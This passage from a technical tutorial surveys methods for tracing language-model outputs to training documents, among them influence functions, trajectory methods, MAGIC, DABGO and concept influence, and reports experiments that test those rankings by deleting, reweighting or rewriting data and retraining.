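Only the first part depends on the attribution method. In the retraining example, the five models trained on unchanged data made the false claim in 54.5 to 65.5 percent of answers. Document scores can't explain that spread, because all five models had the same training data.

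### What influence functions estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence functions often fail to predict retraining. They divided the discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm start:** The formula starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the beginning and may reach a different solution.
- **Proximity:** Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their present values.
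- **Non-convergence:** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Training for longer would then change the model even with no document missing.
- **Linearization:** The formula extends a very small change in a document's weight along a straight line.
- **Solver error:** The computer only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

The last two are errors in the calculation. The first three mean that the calculation estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures, and they caused most of the discrepancy in every neural network that Bae and colleagues studied. In a small two-layer language model, non-convergence mattered most.

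They named that other question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the finished model would change if further training raised the loss on one document while penalizing changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation for language models, and it still makes sense when training stops early.

To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues deleted one random training image at a time and checked how well influence functions ranked the resulting changes in loss. These are the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

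| Network | Retraining from the beginning | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This is good evidence that a score describes the effect of a small change to the existing model, but it does little to show that the score predicts what deleting a document would do. The retraining columns are a harsh test, though, because a random image probably has so little effect that small chance variations in training could easily hide it, whereas a developer usually tests the documents with the highest scores.

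Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. That is reasonable for a developer who plans to read and judge each document, but the PBRF is less helpful for predicting what the next model will do without those documents. Linearization error also rose sharply as they removed more examples, so the scores are less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting a large group of documents than the effect of deleting one.

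### Errors in methods that follow the training run

TracIn and similar methods don't assume that training has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested SGD-influence, a method of this kind that also estimates how later training steps change a document's effect. They left one document out of one training step, completed the run as before, and measured the change in loss.

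The largest correctable error arose because SGD-influence, like TracIn, doesn't account for the AdamW optimizer. A new version that follows AdamW's actual updates did better in all four settings. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

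Most of the remaining error came from treating each change as linear. This error accumulates until training ends, and a high learning rate makes it larger at every step. Scores are therefore less reliable for documents used early in training. If a developer's top documents all come from the first few hundred steps, it would be wise to test them by retraining before acting on the list.

Leaving a document out of one step is a smaller change than deleting it from the dataset. With three epochs, the model would still train on the document twice. The method's improved correlations are for single steps, so they don't show how well it predicts the effect of cleaning the data.

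### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to what a developer would do. They studied whether four fine-tuned models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. One influential training example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that she is fictional.

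For each model, they took the examples at both ends of the influence ranking, usually 2.5 percent of the data at a time. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples had much larger effects in both directions, and rewriting influential examples had more effect than rewriting random ones.

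They found much the same pattern when they tested whether OLMo2-7B refused harmful requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on a benchmark called HarmBench, where higher is safer. The table shows the score after each change:

| Change | Examples ranked most helpful to refusal | Examples ranked most harmful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
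| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. The control matters because rewriting random examples also lowered the score, by 0.210, about half the 0.425 drop from rewriting the most helpful examples in the same way (last row).

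The experiments support using influence scores to choose which examples to edit. For the wildfire model, correcting the false post might work better than deleting it. But a rewritten document teaches the model something new, so a strong effect from rewriting doesn't show that the original document caused the original output. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction.

Rewriting examples can also have too strong an effect. After the supposedly helpful examples were rewritten to encourage refusal, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

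Broad habits seem particularly hard to remove by deleting training data. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 blog post, used many standard attribution methods to find the training data linked to a fine-tuned OLMo model's habits, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. After they filtered out that data and retrained the model, most of the habits barely changed.

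In the news summaries discussed earlier, by contrast, removing examples greatly reduced one kind of error. The difference may be that many documents can teach a habit such as using bold type, and the model may have learned some of that habit during pretraining. Deleting documents is more likely to work for a false claim that has only a few sources.

### When two methods disagree

Trying a second attribution method takes less computation than retraining, but the result can be hard to interpret. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods that used the same kind of information. When methods used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65 percent only between word overlap and embeddings.

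Two gradient methods can therefore agree because they share the same weaknesses. A document that both gradient and embedding methods rank high is a more interesting candidate, but it could still rank high because of its format. In several cases, both kinds of method grouped safety refusals with examples about a model's knowledge cutoff, even though the subjects were unrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Choosing the method before looking at the lists, and reporting any other methods tried, makes this harder.

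Jiao and colleagues avoid having to choose between methods by planting documents that an accurate method should find. In one test, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones. Attribution methods became much worse at finding the unsafe examples when the ordinary data also included safe refusals to similar requests. In a second test, which traced facts to supporting documents, they paraphrased text so that methods couldn't rely on shared wording.

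On some tasks, tools that don't estimate influence, such as text classifiers, did as well as attribution methods or better. A developer who wants to remove toxic examples may not need attribution, because a toxic example is worth removing whether or not it affected a particular answer. Finding planted documents is only indirect evidence that a method measures influence, since the method could find them by their style.

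### Why rankings fail

Four common causes leave different signs in the display:

| Cause | Ranked list | Histogram | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate curvature | The same few documents appear near the top for unrelated texts | A few extreme scores for almost every text | Score again with different damping or another gradient method |
| Randomness between training runs | Nothing unusual, until a model trained with another seed gives a different top ten | A similar shape, with different documents at the ends | Train and score several models |
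| Near-duplicates | Several entries have almost the same text and similar scores | A small cluster instead of one outlier | Remove every copy together |
| Effects spread over many documents | The top scores are close to those below them | Most scores lean slightly to one side | Remove larger groups and compare with random groups of the same size |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, DataInf's way of averaging inverses can put the wrong document first without leaving any visible trace.

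Near-duplicates make a retraining test easy to misread. Suppose a model trained on ten copies of a post makes a claim in 60 percent of its answers. When it is retrained with nine copies, the rate is 59 percent, and with none it is 20 percent. Testing the removal of each copy separately would suggest that each adds one percentage point, for a total of ten, but removing all ten lowers the rate by 40 points.

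If the training data contains ten copies of a post and the top ten documents include only four of them, removing those documents leaves six copies in the data and may barely change the output. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the post didn't matter. Before the test, the developer can catch most of the remaining copies by searching for distinctive phrases from the top documents, then using an embedding search to find paraphrases.

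Results can also be weak because the effect is spread across many documents. If 2,000 documents each make a phrase slightly more likely, removing ten of them will do little, no matter how accurate the scores are. Removing the top 1, 5 and 20 percent would show whether the effect grows with the number of documents removed. The control groups are essential because removing a fifth of the data can change a model in many ways.

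### Better estimates

#### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom got much better results by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training gives the same model every time. Their method, MAGIC, can then work backward through the training run to compute exactly how a tiny change in each document's weight would affect the query text.

MAGIC was tested on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it with LoRA and removing random sets containing 1 percent of the training data. MAGIC achieved a linear datamodeling score of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image model, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing method scored 0.25. MAGIC's predicted losses were close in size to the real ones, whereas predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by more than a factor of ten.

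The results are strong evidence that the older methods scored poorly largely because of their approximations. Part of the gap comes from the test, however, because TRAK and EK-FAC estimate how models trained on a given dataset behave on average, while this test measured one specific model. MAGIC's score also fell as the share of data removed grew toward 20 percent, because even an exact slope gives accurate predictions only near the starting point.

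MAGIC suits a developer who wants to know why a particular model gave an answer. A developer deciding what to delete before training with a new seed would have to average the results over several seeds. MAGIC also requires that small changes in the data have a smooth effect on training, and many standard setups need adjustments to meet this condition.

Each query text takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once. For one phrase, that is less than the 15 training runs in the retraining example, and it gives a score for every document. For 20 phrases, it would take as much computation as 60 to 100 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes two methods, MAGE and SPELL, to reduce this computation by estimating the scores for many texts from a limited number of passes.

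#### DABGO

DABGO, from Berdoz and colleagues, works backward from the output. It trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, making one slightly better at producing the output and the other slightly worse. It then measures the loss of every training passage under both copies and ranks the passages with the largest differences highest. This assumes that training on a passage affects the output about as much as training on the output affects the passage's loss.

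This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage, but each new output still requires two passes through the training data. DABGO also ranks passages by the absolute difference, so its ranking doesn't separate positively attributed passages from negatively attributed ones. To use it in LLM Attributor, a developer would need to keep the sign of the difference.

Berdoz and colleagues tested it on two small models in the style of GPT-2. They trained each model for one more step on the top ten passages and measured the relative change in the output's probability:

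| Method | Wikipedia model | Literature model |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Random | 8.8% | 50.0% |

TrackStar did barely better than random passages, although it had beaten BM25 and Gecko in a similar one-step test on an 8-billion-parameter model. The earlier test measured increases in the probability of short factual answers, while this one counted changes in either direction for whole generated passages. Berdoz and colleagues also ran TrackStar without the part of its curvature correction that depends on the query.

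The extra training step resembles DABGO's own calculation, so retraining gives better evidence. For four outputs of the literature model, the top 20, 50 or 100 passages were removed and the model was trained again from scratch. Removing the passages DABGO chose raised the loss on the output more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. However, four outputs from a tiny model are too little evidence to show how DABGO would perform on the models that developers use.

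### Scoring a concept instead of a sentence

A developer who tries to trace a trait such as malice from a single output sentence may get a misleading list of training documents. *Concept Influence* gives the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice. Ordinary influence functions highly ranked training text about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental details in the answer. The paper's new method highly ranked text about conspiracy theories, oppression and crime.

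The method first finds a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to the trait. It then replaces the gradient of the query text's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the model's activation along that direction, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on mixtures of half ordinary examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept scores separated the two ends of the ranking better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on the whole mixture.

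The retraining makes this good evidence that the ranking matters for broad traits. But finding harmful documents when they make up half the data is much easier than finding one bad post among thousands. A concept score also won't help much with a specific claim about Hawaii unless the model has a usable direction for that claim.

Simpler versions of the idea may be enough. One skips gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. On a real set of assistant conversations, training on the 5 percent of examples it rated safest produced a model that scored the same for following instructions as one trained on the full dataset (67), with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. The fast version sometimes failed when the training examples were very different from the test questions,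 as with mistakes in math problems.

### Using an imperfect ranking to save time

A ranking can be useful for finding documents even if it predicts the effects of retraining poorly. Suppose a training set of 10,000 documents contains one false post, and a method ranks it in the top 100 half the time. Reading those 100 documents gives a 50 percent chance of finding the post, compared with 1 percent for 100 random documents.

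But a text search might work just as well, as with Louis's definition of an IPO. Attribution is more likely to be worth the extra computation when the developer doesn't know which words to search for, or when a search returns hundreds of documents that need to be ranked better.

The time saving also depends on the developer recognizing the right document. A conspiracy theory or a planted error is obvious to someone who knows the facts, and the developer can justify deleting it without proving that it caused the output. An ordinary document that encourages a certain style is harder to spot, and reading it won't show whether it affected the output, so the developer needs the retraining test.
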